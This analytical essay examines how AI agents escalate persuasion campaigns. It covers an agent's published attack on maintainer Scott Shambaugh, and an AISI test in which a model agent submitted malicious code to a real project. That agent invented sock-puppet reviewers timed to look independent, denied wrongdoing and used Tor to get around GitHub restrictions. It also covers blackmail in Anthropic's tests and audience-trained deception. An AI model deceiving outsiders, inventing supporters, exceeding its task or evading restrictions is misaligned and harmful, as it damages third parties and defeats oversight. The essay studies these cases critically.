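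Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no elaborate tricks for getting around a model's safety training and no mention of revenge. An agent with this file could easily treat a closed pull request as bullying and a public counterattack as standing its ground. But one case can't establish that the wording caused the attack, since nobody ran the same agent on the same day without that wording.

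It is also unclear who wrote the personality file. Some lines have a human's spelling mistakes and others read like AI text. The operator doesn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech appeared, and mentions that the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, the social network for agents. Moltbook could have influenced the file. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the site, describes how an OpenClaw agent that joins fetches a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows the steps in it. But the instructions it quotes encourage agents to take part and "be the friend who shows up", which is very different from telling them never to back down. Earlier versions of the personality file could settle the question, but the operator shared only one version, although Shambaugh had asked to see the file's history.

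### Did anyone order the attack?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. If the agent acted autonomously, the operator may have written it a combative personality file, or the agent may have gradually edited itself to become combative. He suspects a mixture of the two.

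Shambaugh's best forensic evidence is the account's activity record. Using public GitHub data and a method suggested by a reader, Robert Lehmann, he found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The third post on The Shamblog reports that the attack came about 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch, during which a person working by hand would have had to sleep. Shambaugh adds that the agent researched him and wrote posts of about a thousand words back to back, faster than a human could. The posts also show many habits of AI prose, whereas the operator's statement rambles and contains spelling errors.

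This is good evidence against a human posing as an AI. But Shambaugh notes that nobody had seen this type of attack before and that humans often do pretend to be bots. He cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, though the figure may include some people who only prompted their agents. His 5% estimate seems about right.

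The activity record is much less useful for telling an autonomous attack from an ordered one. An operator could type a one-line order in ten seconds, and the agent would then work through the night as it did before. Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator could have sent messages at any time during the 59 hours, and that outsiders have no logs apart from the agent's activity on GitHub. This is partly because OpenClaw, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), stores all its data on the user's own machine, with no central server. The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

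Several of Shambaugh's reasons for thinking the agent more likely acted on its own than at its operator's direction depend on the operator's honesty. The operator denies giving the order, but has an obvious interest in denying it. The agent wrote on GitHub that its operator had given it guidance only after the incident, but in the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh advises against relying on the comment. The operator's statement and a post by the agent contain the same personality file, but the operator could publish on the agent's blog, so the two copies aren't independent.

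The agent's behaviour is more persuasive evidence that the operator didn't order the attack. The agent apologised and didn't attack anyone else, whereas someone who had ordered the attack for fun would probably have wanted it to continue. The operator also had little reason to expect that a dispute over a minor code change would attract much attention.

Sceptics point out that a person could easily have staged the attack. Willison thought it looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but he noted that an operator could trivially prompt one to do it while keeping full control. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog found the attack too different in tone from the agent's other posts and suspected that a person was using the agent as a character and had taken the rejection personally. Shambaugh had argued that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece through their websites.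 Another commenter replied that a person would have asked for an emotional response to discrimination, which sounds harmless, rather than for a smear.

The operator's conduct gives sceptics more reason for doubt. The operator stayed anonymous, waited six days to make a statement and apologised half-heartedly. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the denials around it suggest the operator left out a "not". Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, which would give a hoaxer a motive, but Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists created it.

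Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* treats the apology as a sign that someone was monitoring the agent. Shambaugh infers the opposite because the attack stayed up afterwards, and an attentive operator would have removed it. Neither inference is strong. The agent checked its own mentions on a schedule, so it could have found the criticism and apologised with no human involved. The operator's message about acting more professionally may instead have prompted the apology. That would mean someone was paying attention, but this explanation relies on the operator's own account and wouldn't show that they ordered the attack.

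Forensic evidence supports the low odds that a human was posing as an AI, but the split between 75% and 20% depends mostly on whether the operator seems believable. A reader who gives no weight to an anonymous witness could reasonably put those two numbers much closer.

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether the agent acted alone or on its operator's instructions, because a tool that smears people on command is as worrying as one that does so unprompted. That is fair from the target's point of view, but the difference matters a good deal for prevention. A rule that a human must approve each post might have stopped an agent acting alone, but an operator who wanted the attack would have approved it. In that case, the agent also didn't go beyond what it was asked to do.

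### Did the agent exceed its scope?

If the operator's account is true, publishing a theory about a maintainer's insecurities went beyond the agent's job, which was to fix bugs and submit the fixes. The instruction "You respond, dont ask me" let the agent answer comments without consulting its operator, but the natural reading is that it could reply in the thread, not investigate the commenter. The attack also broke the file's only real rule, and it is hard to think of a clearer violation. The operator's later remark about acting more professionally suggests that they agreed. And if the agent, rather than the operator, wrote "Don't stand down" into the file, that line can't count as the operator's permission.

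The same instructions also support the opposite conclusion, that the agent acted within them. The operator had told the agent to blog about its dealings on GitHub, which included Shambaugh's rejection, and to "respond how you want". The personality file encouraged it to push back and call things out, and allowed nearly everything else. The file ends by telling the agent that it is "yours to evolve", so the agent also had permission to edit it. The rule against being an asshole left the agent to decide what counted, and the agent's posts present the attack as a stand against discrimination. When the operator learned about the reaction, they made one mild remark and kept the agent running, which is less than people usually do when their instructions have been violated.

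If this second argument is right, defining escalation as growth beyond the scope is awkward, because an agent with fewer limits has less to exceed, and an agent with none can never escalate, however much damage it does. The fault would then lie entirely in how the operator delegated the work. The operator gave a largely unsupervised system the means to publish, told it not to ask questions and planned to learn what it had done by reading its blog. That was reckless even if they never imagined this particular post. Whether they are also legally liable is a separate question.

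But the operator's permission couldn't cover everything the agent did. Some of the limits that users take for granted protect the users themselves, who can waive them. Ana could tell her agent to be blunt with the members and accept that some of them will dislike her for it. Other limits protect outsiders, and an operator can't waive those, even by telling the agent that anything is allowed. Shambaugh hadn't agreed to let anyone publish invented claims about him. On this reading, the agent went beyond any permission its operator could give, and the operator's reckless delegation made that likely.

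### Hundreds of thank-you notes

It is hard to tell how common attacks like this one are. In November 2026, the researcher Matias (2026) was still asking for examples of agents used for harassment, and whether anyone was collecting them. The case he linked to was Shambaugh's. He expects both deliberate and unintended harassment by agents to become more common. In an earlier case, a campaign got out of control without any hostility.

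The non-profit Sage has run AI Village since April 2025. In this public experiment, AI agents with their own computers and a group chat pursue an open-ended goal for hours every day. Their first goal was to raise as much money for charity as they could. The four agents collected $1,984, of which $1,481 went to Helen Keller International and the rest to the Malaria Consortium, according to *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*. One agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided to thank the donors by email, because thank-you notes are known to increase follow-up donations, and drafted the message.

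For Christmas Day 2025, Sage gave the agents a new goal, "Do random acts of kindness". Willison investigated after a Claude agent emailed Rob Pike, one of the designers of the programming language Go, to thank him. Pike replied in public with a string of obscenities, which Hawking reports with some sympathy in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*. According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents took their goal to mean sending "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, also complained. The agents then turned to drafting rules about consent and building a prototype of an opt-in platform.

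The Christmas emails barely count as persuasion, since a thank-you note makes no request. The planned message to the donors does count, because it was meant to bring in more money, though donors might have mistaken it for simple gratitude. In both cases, the agents' instructions didn't limit whom they could contact or how often. The Christmas emails stayed warm in tone as the agents sent more of them to more people, but Pike was still furious. Willison objected that thanks from an AI system can't feel meaningful.

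He nevertheless considers the attack on Shambaugh significantly worse, because the AI Village agents weren't trying to damage anyone's reputation to get their way. That seems right, so the number of messages an agent sends is a poor measure of the harm it does. A cap on messages would have caught the Christmas emails early, but it would have missed the attack on Shambaugh, which was a single blog post.

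The two cases also differ in how much outsiders can check. AI Village lets anyone replay what its agents did, so Willison could trace the email to Pike back to the goal Sage had set. In MJ Rathbun's case, the messages that would show whether anyone asked for the attack are on the machine of an operator whose name nobody has published.

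## Inventing other people to support the message

If Ana's agent signs an email to the members as a neighbour who doesn't exist, it is using a fabricated identity, an invented person whom the agent controls and presents as real and independent. Unlike impersonating Ana, which would deceive the members about who is speaking, this deceives them about how many people agree. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, used one name throughout and did not invent other people.

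The number of people who agree matters because each independent opinion is evidence. Suppose a member thinks the boiler is equally likely to be beyond repair or not. Suppose also that neighbours who inspect a boiler call it beyond repair nine times in ten when it is, and three times in ten when it isn't. One neighbour's opinion then triples the odds that it is beyond repair, to 3 to 1, and a second neighbour who inspected it separately triples them again, to 9 to 1. But if Ana's agent invented the second neighbour, the odds should stay at 3 to 1, because the agent would have written the same thing about a good boiler. A member who believes the message is then 90% sure that the boiler is beyond repair, when the evidence supports only 75%.

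Proof of Ana's identity doesn't expose the invented neighbour, because her emails come from her account and the neighbour's message isn't presented as hers. A delegation token would name Ana and her agent on the messages that carry it, but an agent inventing a neighbour would send that neighbour's message from another account without a token. Members would need some assurance that each account belongs to a different human, which specialists call proof of personhood.

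### Invented people and borrowed names

A message can also carry a real person's name without that person's consent. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as a community of experts based in Israel but appears to be at the centre of a Russian influence operation that OpenAI exposed. The institute lists at least three current and former Council experts as affiliates, none of whom had heard of it. People ran the operation and used ChatGPT to write their social media posts.

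Using a real expert's name gives a message the benefit of her reputation, and anyone who looks up the name will find her. But she can object, and a suspicious reader can ask her about the message. An invented person has no reputation and may fail a background check, but there is nobody to disown the message, and a reader who writes to check will get a reply from whoever invented the person.

### An agent that endorsed its own code

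The best-documented case of an agent inventing supporters comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which each agent had to break into a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and find a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models over 122 runs to compare an existing range with a new one.

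Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

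Most of the actions came from one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they don't represent 19 separate decisions to attack someone. An agent also left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these accounts. The runs were therefore not fully independent, and the one-in-five rate may overstate how often Mythos 5 starts behaving this way on its own. Several agents can also share one invented person, so an account's history may not be the work of a single agent.

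In the most serious run, the agent failed to solve the challenge by the intended methods. It then noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly connected to GitHub and wrongly concluded that an outsider's project there was part of its target, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). The project, myNetwork, had nothing to do with AISI. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the developer's email address happened to use a domain the agent had already come across inside the test, which encouraged the mistake.

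The agent opened a GitHub account under an invented name and submitted malicious code to the project. It researched the maintainers and wrote to them under other made-up names. When an outsider publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. It replaced the code with a new malicious version while claiming to have corrected an accident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

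The agent then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong with it. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that summarises the model's reasoning. The agent planned to post the review a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the review "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for "the independent verification".

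That plan matters more than the number of accounts, because the agent chose the timing to make one opinion look like two. People have innocent reasons for keeping two accounts, and a program might open a second one because the first had stopped working. The wording of the plan comes from AISI's summary, not a transcript, but the posts are consistent with it.

### How people stopped it

Sinan Can Demir, the outsider who raised the alarm, was a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. According to SC Media, he told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI agent. He began to doubt his conclusion after both accounts contradicted him. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The project's maintainer closed the request for security reasons.

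Demir's doubt was reasonable, because two people who had apparently read the code disagreed with him and he couldn't tell that they were one agent. He resolved it by testing the code, since the result didn't depend on how many people vouched for it. Few other kinds of persuasion allow such a test. A tenant, for example, can't test a landlord's promise this way and usually has to go by what the neighbours seem to think.

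AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but says that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it. According to the diagram Willison reproduces, the agent briefly reached the isolated environment where Demir tested its code. A less careful person might have run the code on an ordinary computer.

AISI itself noticed the unsanctioned activity on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began. Its security team's general monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted.

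The response was fast, but the delay before it is worrying. The evaluation had no live monitoring. The agent answered Demir's warning, so he must have posted it before AISI shut the runs down, and quite possibly before AISI knew anything was wrong. The alarm was also triggered by the agent's connection rather than its deception, so it would have missed an agent that opened false accounts over an ordinary connection.

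### What AISI blames, and how far the test conditions excuse the model

AISI says the agent acted to complete its task, and Anthropic likewise found that the model was not pursuing aims of its own, according to Infobae. The agent kept looking for ways to solve a hard problem, and some of those it found involved deceiving people. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or forbidden it to, and AISI had not thought that models with alignment training (training meant to make them behave as intended) needed an explicit instruction against deception.

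In some runs, AISI mistakenly gave agents on the new, more difficult range the prompt written for the old one. This led them to believe, wrongly, that they could not succeed without going beyond the task. A task that seems impossible may plausibly push an agent towards drastic methods, and Opus 4.6 invented a missing email under similar pressure. But AISI reports that in some runs agents behaved this way even with the correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

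AISI had also deliberately given the agents open internet access. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that access and the disabled filters. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use and that the parties had different expectations of how internet-enabled tests would run. Both companies have an interest in stressing the test conditions, but AISI makes much the same point about its own set-up.

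Internet access is the weaker excuse, because an agent that handles someone's mail or publishes on their behalf needs to reach real people, so ordinary users give their agents that access all the time. The disabled filters matter more, because public versions of these models normally run with them. These filters were classifiers, programs that screen a model's work for signs of a cyberattack. They might well have stopped the malicious code. It is less clear whether they would have caught a short, polite comment praising the code, since the comment contains nothing dangerous by itself. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, but this incident didn't test that claim.

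The task is another reason for caution, because AISI had asked the agents to play the attacker, and human attackers routinely deceive people to get into a network, whereas Ana's agent has a petition to circulate. The incident shows that a current model can think of inventing an independent reviewer and carry out the plan over many hours, but not how often an agent would do this for a petition.

### Did the agent know the people were real?

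In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. iTnews reports that the model reasoned at one point that "GitHub is genuinely real", but still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. If it believed that, inventing a reviewer was more like making a move in a game than telling a lie.

AISI had planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but METR does not appear to have published one. Instead, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. Kumari calls them a joint review in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, but AISI (2026) says Anthropic carried out its analysis independently. The two analyses provide some check on each other, but neither comes from a disinterested party, since AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model.

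The evidence makes it harder to accept that the model was honestly confused about whether its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's technical report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model in simulated copies of the original evaluation. It often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. According to The Indian Express, the model never gave a faulty argument that a target was real. An honestly confused model should sometimes make that mistake too.

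Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the original transcripts. Infobae reports that the model, in its reasoning, called the project's maintainers part of the simulation but described other users in the same conversation as real. If Demir was one of those users, the agent lied to someone it thought was real.

Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the transcript. The model began the attack in 83% of these replays, but in 13% when researchers had first edited its own notes to warn that real people could be hurt. After starting the attack, it gave up in 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers inserted clear evidence that the developers were real. AISI also edited a summary of the model's progress to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express. The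 two teams may have introduced their warnings at different stages or worded them differently, which could explain the different results.

In Anthropic's replays, the model's belief about the targets affected what it did, at least before the attack began. After that, evidence that the people were real changed almost nothing, so the belief can't excuse the model's later actions. Kumari reports that three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies, though Mythos 5 showed them most strongly.

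AISI said it had never before seen an AI system deceive a real person this severely in the real world without being prompted, according to a statement quoted by Liu and Gold in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*. Anthropic called the deception a severe form of dishonesty that it had not observed in any internal evaluation.

### A service that sold invented supporters

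People were using AI models to run invented supporters before agents began inventing them unprompted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that ran more than 100 false accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The accounts promoted moderate political views and engaged with tens of thousands of real users, though none of their posts went viral. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the operation supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests, among others. Anthropic banned the operator. It thought the content resembled a state-backed campaign but could not confirm a link to any state.

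The operator chose the clients, the political aims and the leanings of each persona. Claude helped to keep the personas consistent and wrote their replies in the appropriate languages. It also decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, which Anthropic considered the most significant part of the case. Claude must have made a great many of these decisions, but each served a deception that a person had ordered. The clients were paying for false supporters, so the campaign did not escalate beyond its scope.

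Models may refuse to invent supporters when someone openly asks them to. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, reports that the fully trained model refused both test scenarios from the start. It also reports that the model needed substantial human direction for most of the work and could not manage networks of personas effectively by itself, but running two accounts in one GitHub discussion is a much smaller job. The refusals are also less reassuring because nobody asked the July agent for false supporters. It invented them to finish a different task.

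### Letters from people who say they didn't write them

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of southern California, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules meant to shift the region away from gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, on a subject where it usually gets a handful of comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company for the campaign.

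According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Five answered. Two said they had sent their letters, and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of disowned letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the sample wasn't random because it included only people who chose to reply. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three might have forgotten. The district drew no firm conclusion.

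Other details are harder to explain by poor memory. Several messages came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura also reports that two North Carolina county commissioners replied to emails from supposed constituents in another CiviClick campaign and learned that these people had not sent them.

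It is unclear whether AI wrote any of the letters to the air district. The Los Angeles Times first reported that it had, and Clevinger denied it after publication. He said the company uses AI elsewhere in its product and in other campaigns, but cited confidentiality when asked how the 20,000 messages came about. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts his denial. Nothing published so far shows that any software chose whom to contact or what to argue without a person's direction.

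Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the letters almost certainly had an influence, but it is not certain that they decided the vote. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action against any penalty on gas appliances, and that about 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against the rules.

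| Case | What people decided | What the AI system decided |
|---|---|---|
| **AISI evaluation, July 2026** | To set a hacking challenge, open the internet and switch off the filters | To attack an outside project, invent a reviewer and time the false review |
| **Influence service, reported in 2025** | The clients, the political aims and the use of false personas | Which posts each persona should react to, and how |
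| **Letters to the air district, 2025** | The aim, the message and the outreach | Nothing that anyone has established |

The air district is now considering a system to verify that a human submits each comment, according to Planning Magazine. This would make it harder for a program to submit comments from people who don't exist. It would do less to address the complaint of the three people who answered, because they are real, and a human could pass the check and still send a letter in someone else's name. To prevent that, the district would also have to confirm that the person submitting each letter is the person whose name is on it.

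## Why agents escalate: what experiments show

MJ Rathbun's operator denied ordering the attack on Scott Shambaugh, and AISI had not told its agents to invent a reviewer. Researchers have tested four possible causes of such behaviour other than direct instructions: rewarding a model for an audience's response, a person blocking an agent's goal, other agents working towards the same goal, and a poor grasp of the task's permitted limits. One campaign can involve several causes. MJ Rathbun had a maintainer in its way, and its personality file included an instruction not to stand down.

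### When only signatures count

Suppose Ana tells her agent to collect as many signatures as it can, and the agent judges its work only by the count. It writes two versions of the appeal. One describes the broken boiler truthfully and asks the member to sign. The other adds, falsely, that the law forces a repair once 150 tenants sign. The agent tries each version on 20 randomly chosen members. Eight sign after reading the truthful version and eleven after reading the misleading one.

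That leaves 160 members. If the same rates hold, the truthful version will bring in 64 more signatures (40% of 160) and the misleading one 88 (55%). The agent sends the misleading version, for a projected total of 107 signatures instead of 83.

This can happen without the agent wanting to deceive anyone, because the count doesn't show which version is true. Even if both versions worked equally well, chance differences between such small groups would lead the agent to choose the false one about half the time.

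Ana's software could subtract a penalty of c signatures for each member who receives a false claim. The misleading version would then score 88 − 160c, against 64 for the truthful one, so the truthful version scores higher if c is more than 0.15. That threshold is the gap between the two signing rates, so a more effective lie needs a bigger penalty. A flat ban on false claims would avoid this calculation, but both a ban and a penalty need a way to recognise false claims, which counting signatures doesn't provide.

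### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this kind of selection on two small models with public weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The instructions for each task required it to stay faithful to the source.

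For every product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions of a text, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played all 20 people, using short biographies. The two biographies that El and Zou print are of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou then trained each model to produce more text like the winning version. In a second variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience would say about both versions.

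To measure the harm, they used a third model, GPT-4o, to check messages written before and after training. It checked sales pitches for unfair or deceptive commercial practices. In speeches and news posts, it counted any figure missing from the source as "disinformation". This second test is crude because it flags true figures that aren't in the source and misses invented quotations that contain no numbers. The table gives the results for the second variant, which won more often on average. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests against the untrained one.

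| Job and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **News posts, Qwen** | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **News posts, Llama** | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. That is about 32 more flagged posts in a set of 1,024, the clearest result in the table. On the same task, Llama's news posts became more accurate. Llama's change in sales is three more pitches in a thousand and could easily be chance. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training variants, and its election figures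 come from different models.

The flagged messages are often only slightly wrong. One news article said a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post said 80. A pitch for a watch case described its "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description didn't mention silicone. The speeches also became harsher after training. Populist phrases such as "take back" appeared in 30% of Qwen's speeches, up from 27%. A plain reference to defending the Constitution became an attack on the "radical progressive left".

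False claims can't account for most of the gains, unless the checking model missed a great many of them. Llama's sales pitches won 5.9 points more often, while the share of misleading ones grew by 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won, nearly all of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Training seems to have pushed the models toward pleasing an audience that couldn't check their claims, with some false claims as a side effect. The models don't seem to have learned that lying wins, as Ana's agent did.

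The pattern also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading sales pitches and populist speeches increased again, by 18% and 19% on average relative to the untrained models. But invented figures in speeches didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, which had risen with the first audience, fell slightly.

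In one test, real people chose between pitches that Llama had written before and after training. They preferred the later ones in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This is close to the gain with simulated customers, so the improvement wasn't just a quirk of GPT-4o mini. El and Zou treated the 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 products, so their statistics overstate how certain the result is. They also didn't test whether real buyers would still prefer a pitch after learning that part of it was false. As they point out, real audiences can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication.

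The experiment suggests that training on audience approval can increase false and inflammatory content even when the instructions demand accuracy. It is limited evidence about agents, because the models wrote single messages and had no tools, so they couldn't contact more people or switch to another channel. Ana's agent also isn't retrained on her petition. It could still do something similar within one campaign by trying different appeals and keeping whichever works, but El and Zou didn't test that.

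Developers can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election speeches, the company's system rejected the job as unsafe. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### A person in the way

An agent may become hostile to a particular person because that person can stop it. Suppose the association's treasurer emails to say that the petition is a mistake and that he will ask the committee to end it on Thursday. The agent could forward his email to Ana. It also has access to years of correspondence, and might threaten him with something in it that he wouldn't want the committee to read.

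In tests published in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave models a good deal of autonomy and put obstacles in the way of their goals. Models from every major developer in the test showed at least some willingness to cause harm, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. In the blackmail scenario, the model could try to prevent something that was about to happen. Anthropic concluded from the models' reasoning that they had acted deliberately and had not simply misunderstood the situation. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints several passages from *Agentic Misalignment*.

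The scenarios were contrived. Anthropic chose the goal, the obstacle and the means of removing it, then observed whether the model would use those means. An agent in an ordinary office would have far more options, such as asking a colleague or giving up, and would seldom encounter a secret and a deadline at the same time. The results therefore show that models could behave this way under pressure, but not how often an agent with a real mailbox would. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in actual use.

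That statement is now out of date if Shambaugh is right that MJ Rathbun probably acted on its own. The agent published its attack without threatening him first, so this wasn't blackmail. But he was blocking the agent's goal, and nobody had designed the situation to provoke an attack, which makes the objection to Anthropic's scenarios less convincing than it was in 2025.

In the replays of the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 began the attack far more often than three other models did. The replays differ from Anthropic's 2025 scenarios in that the project's maintainers weren't threatening to shut the agent down or take away its goal. But the results suggest that newer models vary greatly in their willingness to treat outsiders as means to an end, so a result from 2025 shouldn't be assumed to hold for all agents.

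### Agents that share a goal

Campaigns can also grow because agents reinforce each other. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network similar to X with 50 accounts, all run by Llama 3.3 70B. They told ten agents to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts.

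The researchers varied what the ten campaign agents knew. In one setting, the agents shared a goal but didn't know who else was working towards it. In another, they had a list of their teammates. In the most organised setting, they also met every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, which a separate agent ranked. The researchers ran each setting three times, for 50 rounds each time.

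| Measure | Shared goal only | Teammates known | Teammates known and tactics discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates** | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| **Similarity of what two campaign agents re-shared (0 to 1)** | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| **Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post** | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| **Comments by ordinary users, per campaign post** | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

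Orlando and colleagues stress that the discussions made little difference. Agents supported each other about as much when they only knew who their teammates were as when they met to plan. One agent's stated reason for re-sharing a post was that several teammates had already engaged with it and "retweeting it again could help increase its visibility".

In the first column, 82% of each campaign agent's re-shares went to its teammates before anyone had told it who they were, although they made up only nine of the 49 other accounts, or 18%. The hashtag probably identified them, since only campaign agents had it at the start. So most of the mutual support came from having the same goal, and the list of names added less.

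The effect of that list is also harder to interpret than it appears. Orlando and colleagues write in the main text that no agent received explicit guidelines on coordination, but in an appendix they describe the prompt containing the teammates' names as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the second description is correct, the agents may have supported their teammates because the prompt told them to.

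When the campaign's agents were better organised, their posts spread further through re-sharing, but the mix of ordinary users who responded stayed about the same. More than 80% of sympathetic users used the campaign's hashtag after seeing ten of its posts, while opponents took longer. The ordinary users were all simulated by the same model as the campaigners, which may have made them unusually easy to persuade.

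The agents did not escalate in the sense of exceeding a scope, because the researchers had ordered an influence campaign and set no limits on it. A random draw also helped decide when agents acted, so the simulation provides little evidence about whether they would post more often if left to themselves. It does show how agents can create a false impression of agreement without inventing anyone. Ten accounts repeating each other look like ten separate opinions, much as an invented neighbour looks like a second opinion.

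Several agents can also send one person too many messages even when each agent stays within its own limit. If three tenants' groups each ran an agent like Ana's, a tenant on all three lists could receive six emails in five days, two from each agent.

### Losing track of the scope

Ana set her limits only by typing them, so a lot depends on how reliably the model follows them. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the intended victim relies on.

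The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran the tests in simulation, using a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

These tests show how often a model given one job went on to do another, more harmful one. They did not measure persuasion, and an agent that exceeds the scope of a hacking task might still respect a limit on emails. The results are relevant to Ana's petition only if the tendency to stay within scope carries over from one kind of work to another, which nobody has established.

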